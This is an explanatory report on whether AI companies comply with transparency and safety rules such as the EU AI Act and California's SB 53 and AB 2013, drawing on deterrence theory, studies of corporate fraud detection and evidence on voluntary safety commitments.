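# Whether AI companies comply with transparency and safety rules that regulators cannot inspect directly

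## What AI companies must disclose and what a regulator can check

Governments that regulate the most capable AI models have so far relied heavily on documents that the companies themselves produce. Depending on the law, a company must publish a summary of a model's training data, write down how it will handle severe risks, or send a regulator the results of its own safety tests. The California law that went furthest in this direction concentrates on transparency and risk management, as the Skadden lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. It creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes. Staff of the California Assembly called the law "very light-touch".

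The argument for disclosure is that AI companies hold information nobody else has. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued in a court brief filed in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that developers control access to the facts about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. But the same monopoly makes it hard to know whether a disclosure is honest. The effectiveness of disclosure rules therefore depends largely on how companies behave when a regulator sees little beyond what they tell it, and on who, if anyone, finds out when they break a rule.

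### Three laws

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can competently do many different tasks and that others can build into many products. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for a fee. A firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model is a "downstream provider", and the duties attached to the underlying model fall on the company that made it.

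The Act's GPAI rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of models that reached the EU market on or after that date. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Every provider must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which a European Commission question-and-answer page explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, also have safety duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, these are in practice models whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations, unless the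 AI Office grants a waiver. Providers can show that they meet the GPAI duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document of July 2025. Those that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and responding to severe risks from their models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, according to the text in AGORA's archive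 of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, is a narrower law that covers many more developers. Since the same day in January 2026, any developer that offers a generative AI system to the Californian public, whatever the developer's size, has had to post documentation about its training data on its own website. The duty extends back to systems released since the start of 2022. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), sets no penalty and names no enforcer. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), suggests that enforcement will likely come through the state's general Unfair Competition Law. A legislative analysis pointed to that law, and California's Justice Department has asked for money from the law's fund to monitor and enforce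 the duty.

### What an outsider can check

Posting the AB 2013 documentation is a publicly checkable duty, because anyone can visit the developer's website and see whether the page is there. Protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and testing the model for dangerous abilities are internal duties. Companies protect weights with access controls and staff procedures that outsiders never see, so poor security can look the same as good security until someone steals something.

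Some documents go to a regulator but not to the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Both these summaries and the reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. In the EU, much of the documentation that GPAI providers must keep goes to authorities or downstream firms, and they have to publish only the training summary. Journalists and researchers can therefore check a small part of what the law requires, and regulators can check somewhat more.

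Even for a document on a public website, checking that it is complete takes much more work than checking that it exists, and checking that it is true takes much more work still.

It takes minutes to check that a disclosure exists, but judging whether it is complete requires knowledge of the law and depends on how precisely the law lists what must be disclosed. SB 53 requires a developer to state, for each new model, facts such as its release date and the languages it supports, which are easy to check for. AB 2013 lists 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material, but it asks only for a "high-level summary" and allows general ranges for the amount of data. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary. OpenAI's California disclosure, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public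 material, partnerships and users. Whether that is complete depends on how one reads "high-level", which remains unsettled. When AB 2013 came before a federal appeals court in November 2026, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see the stated reason for a redaction, but they would need the unredacted text to judge whether that reason is a good one.

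It is hard to check whether a company's disclosures are true. Suppose a company's safety framework describes strict controls on who can copy the model weights. A regulator can confirm from public information that the description is on the website and covers every topic the statute lists, but somebody has to look inside the company to confirm that the controls exist. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This ban increases the consequences for a company if a lie is discovered, but it gives the state no new way to detect one.

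### Why the regulator cannot simply look

Regulators fail to see inside AI companies for several different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes the law gives regulators no power to inspect companies. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but its text does not provide for officials to enter a company, test a model or send in an external auditor. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents, but the Attorney General needs some ground for suing first. California is now reconsidering this. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI recommended placing safety auditors inside the leading companies. Under Anthropic's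 proposal, the companies would pay into a state-run fund so that no auditor takes money directly from the company it audits.

From August 2025 to August 2026, GPAI providers had legal duties in the EU, but the AI Office's powers to enforce them had not yet taken effect. During that year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office supported implementation, received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges about whether a company's practice meets the rules. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines, but it still prefers to begin with these dialogues.

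Regulators may also be short of staff. The unit that took up the new EU powers had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though the AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. By October, the Commission was being criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). California has a similar problem. For a separate AI bill in 2025, the state's Justice Department estimated that it would need 28 staff positions plus outside consultants with AI expertise, and reported that it could not implement the bill without new money, according to a California Legislature analysis.

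The AI Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits this exception to models whose sole purpose is such work, and adds that the duties apply in full once a company markets the model. The exception matters because a laboratory's most capable system may be one it has not released. SB 53 goes further by covering models still in training and requiring summaries of risk from internal use. However, the company writes those summaries itself, and it can replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one.

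A regulator with a clear legal power often still depends on the company's own figures. Whether SB 53 applies depends on how many computing operations went into a model, including later fine-tuning, and everyone except the developer has to estimate that number. California's legislators evidently saw the problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. In Europe, the AI Office opened its enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending providers formal requests for documents or answers. It still relies on what the companies tell it, though misleading replies carry a penalty. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more demanding than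 their official title, "Simple request for information", implied.

Both jurisdictions try to make up for this by taking reports from people with inside knowledge. The AI Office runs a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for downstream firms that suspect a model's provider of breaking the rules. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

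### What a company can do in response

A company fully complies with a duty of this kind when it produces the required document, the document is accurate and informative, and the company's practice matches it. In formal compliance, the company does what the rule literally requires but withholds the information or protection that the rule was meant to produce. For example, a training-data summary might answer every item on the list with some variant of "publicly available information from the internet." The two are often hard to tell apart, partly because a company can have an ordinary commercial reason to be vague. Elon Musk's company xAI has argued in court that even a partial account of its data sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

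A company can also respond by claiming that the rule does not apply. Under these laws, the company normally makes the first judgement about whether its model crosses a threshold, and its claim may well be correct. The European Commission found the boundary uncertain enough to issue *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which address when a model counts as general-purpose. Companies have even more discretion over updates to existing models. AB 2013 requires new documentation when a change "materially" alters what a system does or how well it performs, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

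A company can also challenge the law in court, as xAI has done with AB 2013. xAI argues, among other things, that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company, and xAI's appeal was still undecided in late November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and xAI has posted a disclosure even as it contests the law. A lawsuit is an open form of resistance, so the state knows which company objects and to what.

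A company conceals information when it withholds or falsifies something the law requires it to disclose, for instance by failing to report a serious incident. Outsiders may be unable to distinguish this from full compliance, because a company that has had no incidents also files no reports.

### When a document is missing

An outsider can confidently observe only that a disclosure is missing from a company's website. The absence is often a violation, but there are several lawful explanations, and anyone counting violations has to rule out each one.

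A company may be complying even if the public cannot find its disclosure. It may fall below a threshold or qualify for an exemption; AB 2013, for example, exempts systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace. It may have given the document only to the authorities. It may also have published the information under another name, since SB 53 allows a developer to include it in a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that companies commonly publish alongside a new model. A missing signature on the EU's Code of Practice is weak evidence of noncompliance because signing is voluntary, although the Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories may face more requests for information.

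The EU and California set different disclosure deadlines for existing models. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a developer launched a chatbot and its underlying model in both Europe and California in early 2025, changed neither afterwards, and had published nothing about training data on its website by December 2026, the EU's rules would generally still allow the omission. The same developer would have been in breach of California's AB 2013 since 1 January 2026, unless an exemption applied.

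## How penalties deter violations that are hard to detect

A company may be tempted to save money by breaking a rule if outsiders cannot see whether it complies. Deterrence prevents violations through the expected penalty for being caught. The standard theory of deterrence comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary and murder.

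### Becker's condition

Becker treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using the same time and money in other ways. In this account, offenders need no unusual motives, because they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

Let Y be the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment, expressed in money. The offender's expected utility is then

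EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a company that cares only about its average profit, and neither seeks nor avoids risk, utility is just money. The expression shrinks to Y − pf. If compliance brings no extra income, violating pays when Y is larger than pf, and the company complies when

p × f > Y,

that is, when the detection probability times the total penalty exceeds the gain from violating. (Becker's p is the chance of conviction, so it also includes the chance that the regulator can prove its case.) The formula lets the offender keep the gain after conviction. If a court takes the gain away as well, that amount counts as part of the penalty.

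Suppose a company has a turnover of $20 billion and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, the kind of cap the EU's AI Act uses. The largest possible fine is $600 million. The company could save $30 million by skipping a set of safety tests. Since $30 million is 5% of $600 million, the threat of the maximum fine deters the company if it thinks the chance of detection is above 5%. But few regulators start with the maximum. If the company expects a fine of $60 million, its estimate has to be above 50%. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, cannot deter this company by itself even if detection is certain, because the company would still be $29 million ahead after paying it.

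Halving the probability of punishment (p) and doubling the fine (f) leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves on enforcement. Investigators and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it from one party to another. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least when p is close to zero and f is very high. He suggested that this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted so few criminals but punished them so harshly. The approach might appeal to a small office like the EU's AI enforcement unit, but it works only if the law permits fines many times larger than the gain from a violation, so a cap on fines limits how far a regulator can take it.

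In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity only for offenders who like risk. Severity matters more for those who dislike risk, although people with experience of the courts often believe that certainty generally matters more. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* surveyed managers at US facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act and found that they responded equally to larger fines and to more likely ones. Becker's model predicts this for a risk-neutral firm, but the managers were choosing between hypothetical scenarios.

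### Lost reputation as part of the penalty

A company that breaks the law may also lose customers or pay more to borrow. If F is the fine and R the value of the lost reputation, the condition becomes p × (F + R) > Y. The two losses can have different probabilities, because a newspaper story may damage a company's reputation even if no regulator proves a violation.

Firms caught breaking the rules can lose far more from damage to their reputation than from legal penalties. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 firms that US authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm, and fewer than half of the firms paid any fine or settlement. But the firms lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. Karpoff and colleagues attributed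 about a quarter of this loss to the market correcting a share price that false accounts had inflated, and about 9% to expected legal penalties. They attributed the remaining two-thirds, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now deal with the firm on worse terms.

Even at that ratio, a $1 million fine in the invented example would not deter the violation, because the total penalty would be $8.5 million, far below the $30 million gain. If exposure would instead cost the company $99 million in lost business, the total would be $100 million, and any detection probability above 30% would be enough to deter it.

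The ratio may not carry over to AI safety rules. Karpoff and colleagues calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other two parts from the fall in the firm's value, so any error in those parts ends up in the reputation figure. More importantly, false accounts deceive the investors and lenders whom the firm needs for future funding. Reputational losses were larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that no court enforces. If an AI company neglects to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, the people at risk are mostly strangers who do no business with the company, so they have none to withdraw. Customers may care, especially large firms that chose the product for its safety record, but they have less at stake than a deceived shareholder.

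### Why systematic violations are harder to hide

How likely a violation is to be detected depends on the kind of violation. An engineer who backdates one test report may be the only person who knows, whereas a company that skips a whole category of tests for years needs many people to stay silent.

A simple formula captures this. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent chance q of exposing it in any given year, and let n be the number of person-years of knowledge, so that 25 people who know for four years make 100. The chance that everybody stays silent throughout is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, and the probability of detection is therefore

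1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year (q = 2%), and three people know for one year, the probability of detection is about 6%. With 100 person-years, it is about 87%. In the invented example, the maximum fine deters the violation if the probability of detection is above 5%, so three person-years would be enough. If the company expected a fine of only $60 million, deterrence would require 35 person-years.

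The 87% probability of detection over 100 person-years assumes that each informed person decides independently whether to talk. Colleagues share an employer, a culture and often the same confidentiality agreement, so whatever keeps one of them quiet probably keeps the others quiet too. Suppose half of all companies have staff so loyal that nobody ever talks, and in the other half each informed person has a 4% chance of talking each year. The average is still 2%, but the probability of detection falls to about 49% because the loyal half is never exposed.

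Many employees also see only part of what their company does. A person who runs one test may not know that the company dropped five others, and someone who knows which tests were run may not know what the company promised the regulator. If only 10 of the 100 person-years belong to people who understand that they are looking at a violation, the chance of detection falls to about 18%. A company can deliberately lower this chance by telling few people and dividing up the work, but staff who do not know what their colleagues are doing tend to work less well together.

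In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who brings fraud to light. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits in the United States and removed smaller firms, dismissed cases and probable nuisance suits, leaving 216 alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they read roughly 800 news items to find out who had first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, regulators outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for policing this kind of fraud, 7%.

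Of the employee whistleblowers who were named, 82% alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Everyone in a company can see what happens to the first person who speaks up, which is another reason to doubt that employees decide independently whether to report.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence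 that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. SB 53 also relies on protecting whistleblowers.

These percentages cover only the frauds that became public. They may also understate the role of employees, since some of the stories the study credits to journalists could have started with an employee's secret tip.

### How much misconduct never comes to light

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the United States, to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who bet on falling share prices) were also looking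 for similar scandals at those companies.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients. Then the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud in the other companies divided by the rate among the former Andersen clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the others, ordinary scrutiny would catch a third of all fraud.

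The actual estimate of the detection rate was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines frauds exposed by auditors and corrections of published accounts, the kinds of misconduct that new auditors were most likely to find. The estimate was 47% for a broader measure of securities fraud and 52% for cases that led to an SEC enforcement release. These are all upper bounds, because the new auditors and the press surely missed some misconduct. From the central estimate, Dyck and colleagues calculated that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since nearly all such cases end in a settlement and no court establishes intent.

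Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. When they repeated their analysis for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Some of the samples are small (auditors exposed only 21 frauds), but the same pattern appears in 168 corrections of accounts.

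Karpoff and colleagues had earlier made a rougher, more optimistic comparison, finding that the number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of firms that corrected their accounts. But a correction suggests that somebody has already noticed a problem, so this comparison leaves out misreporting that stays hidden.

If one violation in three comes to light, the penalty must be more than three times the gain. For the invented company that means more than $90 million. A third is also well below the 87% from the formula. With 100 person-years of knowledge, it corresponds to an annual chance of exposure of about 0.4% per informed person, and this counts exposure by everyone, including auditors and reporters. Employees brought out 17% of the known cases, which suggests, very roughly, that they exposed about 6% of all frauds. (The two studies define fraud differently, so this is no more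 than an order of magnitude.)

The chance of detecting a violation of an AI company's internal duties could easily be lower than a third. Auditors, analysts, and short sellers examine a listed company's accounts, as do law firms that sue whenever its share price drops sharply. No comparable group checks whether an AI company ran the safety tests it described. However, AI companies employ many people who care a great deal about safety, and some may be more willing to speak out than an accountant in the 1990s was.

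### Do companies react when others are punished?

According to deterrence theory, companies must also notice penalties to be deterred by them. A fine against one company should make its competitors more afraid of being fined, and therefore more careful.

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested whether penalties against one company influence others in the United States. They picked eight serious cases that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had publicized in 2000, with penalties ranging from five months in prison to a $9 million fine. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries. Only 42% recognized the case from their own industry, but 89% could remember a fine against some other company, and 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some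 time led their firm to act. Usually the firm reviewed its existing programme. About a third of firms had bought or changed equipment, which is stronger evidence of deterrence because it costs money.

These findings fit the theory, but there was little sign of the fear of punishment that should connect them. Managers who thought detection and a fine were likely were no more likely to report taking action than managers who thought them unlikely. The managers also knew little about penalties. Of those willing to guess the fine in a case from their industry, 68% guessed too low, by a factor of about ten. The typical manager could recall eight company fines nationwide in the last year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year.

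Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminds firms that already intend to comply to check whether they do, and reassures them that competitors who cheat are punished. They quote Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War and believed that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% were caught and punished.

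The survey relied on firms to report their own good behaviour, which weakens its findings. It also compared managers' current fears with actions taken at any time in the past, so a manager who acted out of fear in 1995 but was no longer afraid in 2001 would count against the theory. Thornton and colleagues also point out that American environmental enforcement was already more than 25 years old, and that explicit threats may matter more when a regulatory programme is young. AI regulation is at that early stage, and AI companies have seen very few penalties.

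### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noted that American firms appeared to comply with environmental rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected plants and usually imposed small fines, or none, for the violations they found. By Becker's condition, most firms should have ignored the rules.

Compliance with environmental rules may be lower than it appears. Thornton and colleagues cite a review which concluded that compliance is widely thought to be higher than deterrence theory predicts, but they also cite a 2003 EPA survey in which about a quarter of the 6,600 facilities with the largest discharges were in "significant noncompliance". That rate is high, but still lower than one would expect if companies only compared small expected fines with large savings.

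Harrington's explanation was targeted inspection. A regulator can leave firms with a clean record mostly alone and watch known violators closely, so a firm that is caught faces close supervision as well as a fine. Suppose a plant saves $300,000 by violating, has a 10% chance of being inspected, and would pay a fine of $1 million. The expected fine is only $100,000, so violating is profitable. If being caught also brings five years of close supervision that costs the plant $500,000 a year, the total penalty rises to $3.5 million and the expected penalty to $350,000. The plant then complies, even though the fine and the number of routine inspections haven't changed. The European Commission's warning that companies outside the Code of Practice may face more requests for information follows a similar logic. But the threat of closer supervision deters firms only if the regulator has the power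 and staff to carry it out, and SB 53 gives California no power to inspect.

Reputation is a rival explanation, because a small fine can come with a large total penalty if neighbours and customers also punish pollution. Some managers in the Thornton survey mentioned people who had lost their job or licence, but most remembered prison terms and big fines.

Firms may also comply out of habit. Once a firm has installed the equipment and trained its staff, nobody recalculates every year whether compliance still pays. Thornton and colleagues compare such firms to a motorist in an unfamiliar city who obeys the speed limit without working out the odds of meeting a police car. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants and found that a general background of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than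 any particular penalty. Such habits take time to form, and the AI rules have been in force for less than two years.

Firms may also comply out of legal caution. Their managers may see breaking the law as unacceptable, or as a risk no lawyer would approve, however unlikely they are to be caught. This caution is hard to separate from a sense of duty. In one study that Thornton and colleagues cite, officials of building companies ranked their duty to follow the building code well above their fear of fines.

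These could all be true, and the surveys cannot show how much each contributes. But the explanations lead to different expectations for AI, because targeted inspection requires a capable regulator and habits of compliance take years of enforcement to form, while reputation and legal caution could encourage compliance as soon as the rules take effect.

### Can we expect large, cautious companies to comply?

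Most of the companies that the strictest AI rules cover are large or well funded, and they employ many lawyers, which is the first reason to expect them to comply. A large company has staff whose job is to find violations and who risk their own careers if they ignore one. Its directors may also be personally exposed. Karpoff and colleagues note that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware can be liable when their firm fails to comply with the law. A large company also has more employees who might disclose a violation. In the Thornton survey, firms with at least 100 employees had about 3.5 times the odds of having acted on news of a penalty elsewhere, other things being equal. Gunningham and colleagues found that most chemical firms with a reputation to protect did substantially more than the law required.

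Large companies have a less encouraging record in finance. The companies in the Andersen study all had more than $750 million in assets and presumably had good lawyers, yet an estimated one in ten was committing securities fraud in an average year. Karpoff and colleagues found that enforcement actions were not concentrated among either small or large firms. Gunningham and colleagues report that deterrence in any form worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. This could mean that large firms comply for better reasons, or that the penalties are too small for them to notice.

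Large organizations also break rules without deciding to. For example, a team with a deadline ignores or misunderstands a policy adopted by head office, and the lawyers there cannot prevent a violation they have not heard about.

Legal caution can lead a company to comply formally without serving the rule's purpose, because the company's aim is to avoid legal trouble. If a company must follow its own published safety framework, a careful lawyer may advise it to promise less. If the law requires a "high-level summary", the lawyer may advise against adding details that a rival or a copyright holder could use.

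Legal caution is a good reason to expect large companies to publish what a law clearly requires on time, since failure would be visible and hard to defend. It is a weaker reason to expect the documents to be informative. Whether it makes companies comply with internal duties depends mostly on whether the people who know about a violation tell the people who worry about legal risk.

### Rules that a regulator can enforce from outside

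Some of these difficulties would disappear if a regulator could tell from a model's behaviour alone whether its provider was complying. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically which rules can be enforced this way. The regulator in the paper has "black-box" access, meaning it can observe how a model performs on a sample of cases but cannot inspect the weights or the training.

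In this model, a provider pays a fee C to enter the market and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a ceiling R, based on how its AI model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator wants violators to stay out voluntarily, so a provider that breaks the rule should not expect to earn back its fee under any licence. The regulator also wants every provider that complies to expect a profit under at least one licence.

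Pass-or-fail tests on a limited sample make mistakes, which makes it difficult to deter providers of bad models. Suppose a share α of bad models pass by luck, the test fee is C, and the market is worth R to a provider that passes. A provider with a bad model then expects to earn α × R, and it will enter whenever that is more than C. With a fee of 15 and a market worth 100, the test deters these providers only if it wrongly passes no more than 15% of bad models. This reverses Becker's condition, because the violator pays a certain fee for an uncertain gain instead of taking a certain gain and risking an uncertain penalty. A stricter test keeps out more bad models, but it also fails more good ones, whose providers may then decide that the fee is not worth paying.

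Singh and colleagues proved that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the violations form what mathematicians call a closed, convex set. Convexity is the important part. It means that if two patterns of test results both count as violations, any random mixture of the two must count as a violation as well. (Closedness is a technical condition about borderline cases.)

Suppose a rule requires an average score above 80 on each of two tests. Model A scores 100 on the first and 70 on the second, and model B scores 70 and 100, so both violate the rule. But a provider that sends each customer at random to A or B averages 85 on both tests and passes, without having improved either model. The regulator cannot fix this by redesigning the licence, because a provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from A and from B. Any licence that makes the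 mixture profitable must therefore make A or B profitable on its own. If the violations instead form a closed, convex set, geometry guarantees that a licence can separate any compliant provider from all of them.

The same problem affects most checklists. A provider violates a checklist if it fails any one item, and the combined set of violations is usually not convex, even when each item would be enforceable by itself. A rule about a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst also has this problem. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead use a weighted average across groups, or treat every mixture of violations as a violation. The weighted average may hide poor service to a small group, and the broader ban excludes some providers that comply.

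In one experiment, a regulator banned three specific patterns of results, and a provider escaped the ban by mixing all three in equal parts. A regulator that also banned the mixtures kept this provider out. In another experiment, the regulator offered licences to two image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on whether the background showed land or water and could not earn back its fee of 15, while the other, which relied less on the background, reached the ceiling of 250. However, the regulator had based its definition of a violation on the bad classifier, so it knew in advance what to look for.

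The theorem holds under strong assumptions. Providers must know how good their models are, maximize expected profit and not coordinate with one another. The regulator must be able to charge for entry and limit what each provider earns, which neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 allows. It must also see the behaviour that customers get. Singh and colleagues warn that real companies may be less rational than this, and that a badly chosen definition of a violation could make weak standards look rigorous.

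Before stating their theorem, Singh and colleagues limit it to rules about results that a regulator can observe, because they take rules about a model's hidden properties to be unenforceable from black-box access. This is the most important restriction for the laws that this report covers, since internal duties, such as protecting the weights or carrying out promised tests, leave no reliable trace in a model's answers.

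## Safety promises without legal penalties, 2023 to 2025

When a company breaks a voluntary promise, the fine in Becker's formula is zero, and it risks only its reputation with customers, staff and governments. Between 2023 and 2025, the leading AI companies made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. How well they kept these promises is a baseline for judging how much legal penalties add to compliance.

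### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Four of the commitments, as given in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), were to test systems before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and publicly report what the systems can and cannot do. The other four covered vulnerability reports from outsiders, watermarks for AI-generated content, research on societal risks, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

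The companies promised to do all this "immediately", but the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. The commitments also covered only future models, which for the first seven signatories meant models more powerful than any then on the market. This left room to argue about whether a given model counted.

The second set of promises came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that each company had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and assess whether its models had crossed them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks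 below those thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, yet compliance with this promise was modest. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The six signatories not listed were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu, though some of them may have published something that METR did not count as a framework.

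### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

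The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the others, came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, even the high scores partly reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

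Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in their table but is listed in their text among eleven companies that scored zero. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that showed how they protect their weights.

A zero on the commitment to protect model weights is weak evidence of poor security. The companies had promised to protect the weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. On the other seven, a company that did everything but disclosed nothing gets the same score as a company that did nothing. The figure could therefore be 17% whether all 16 companies guard their weights well or most guard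 them badly. Several signatories hardly develop models of their own and may have had few weights to guard.

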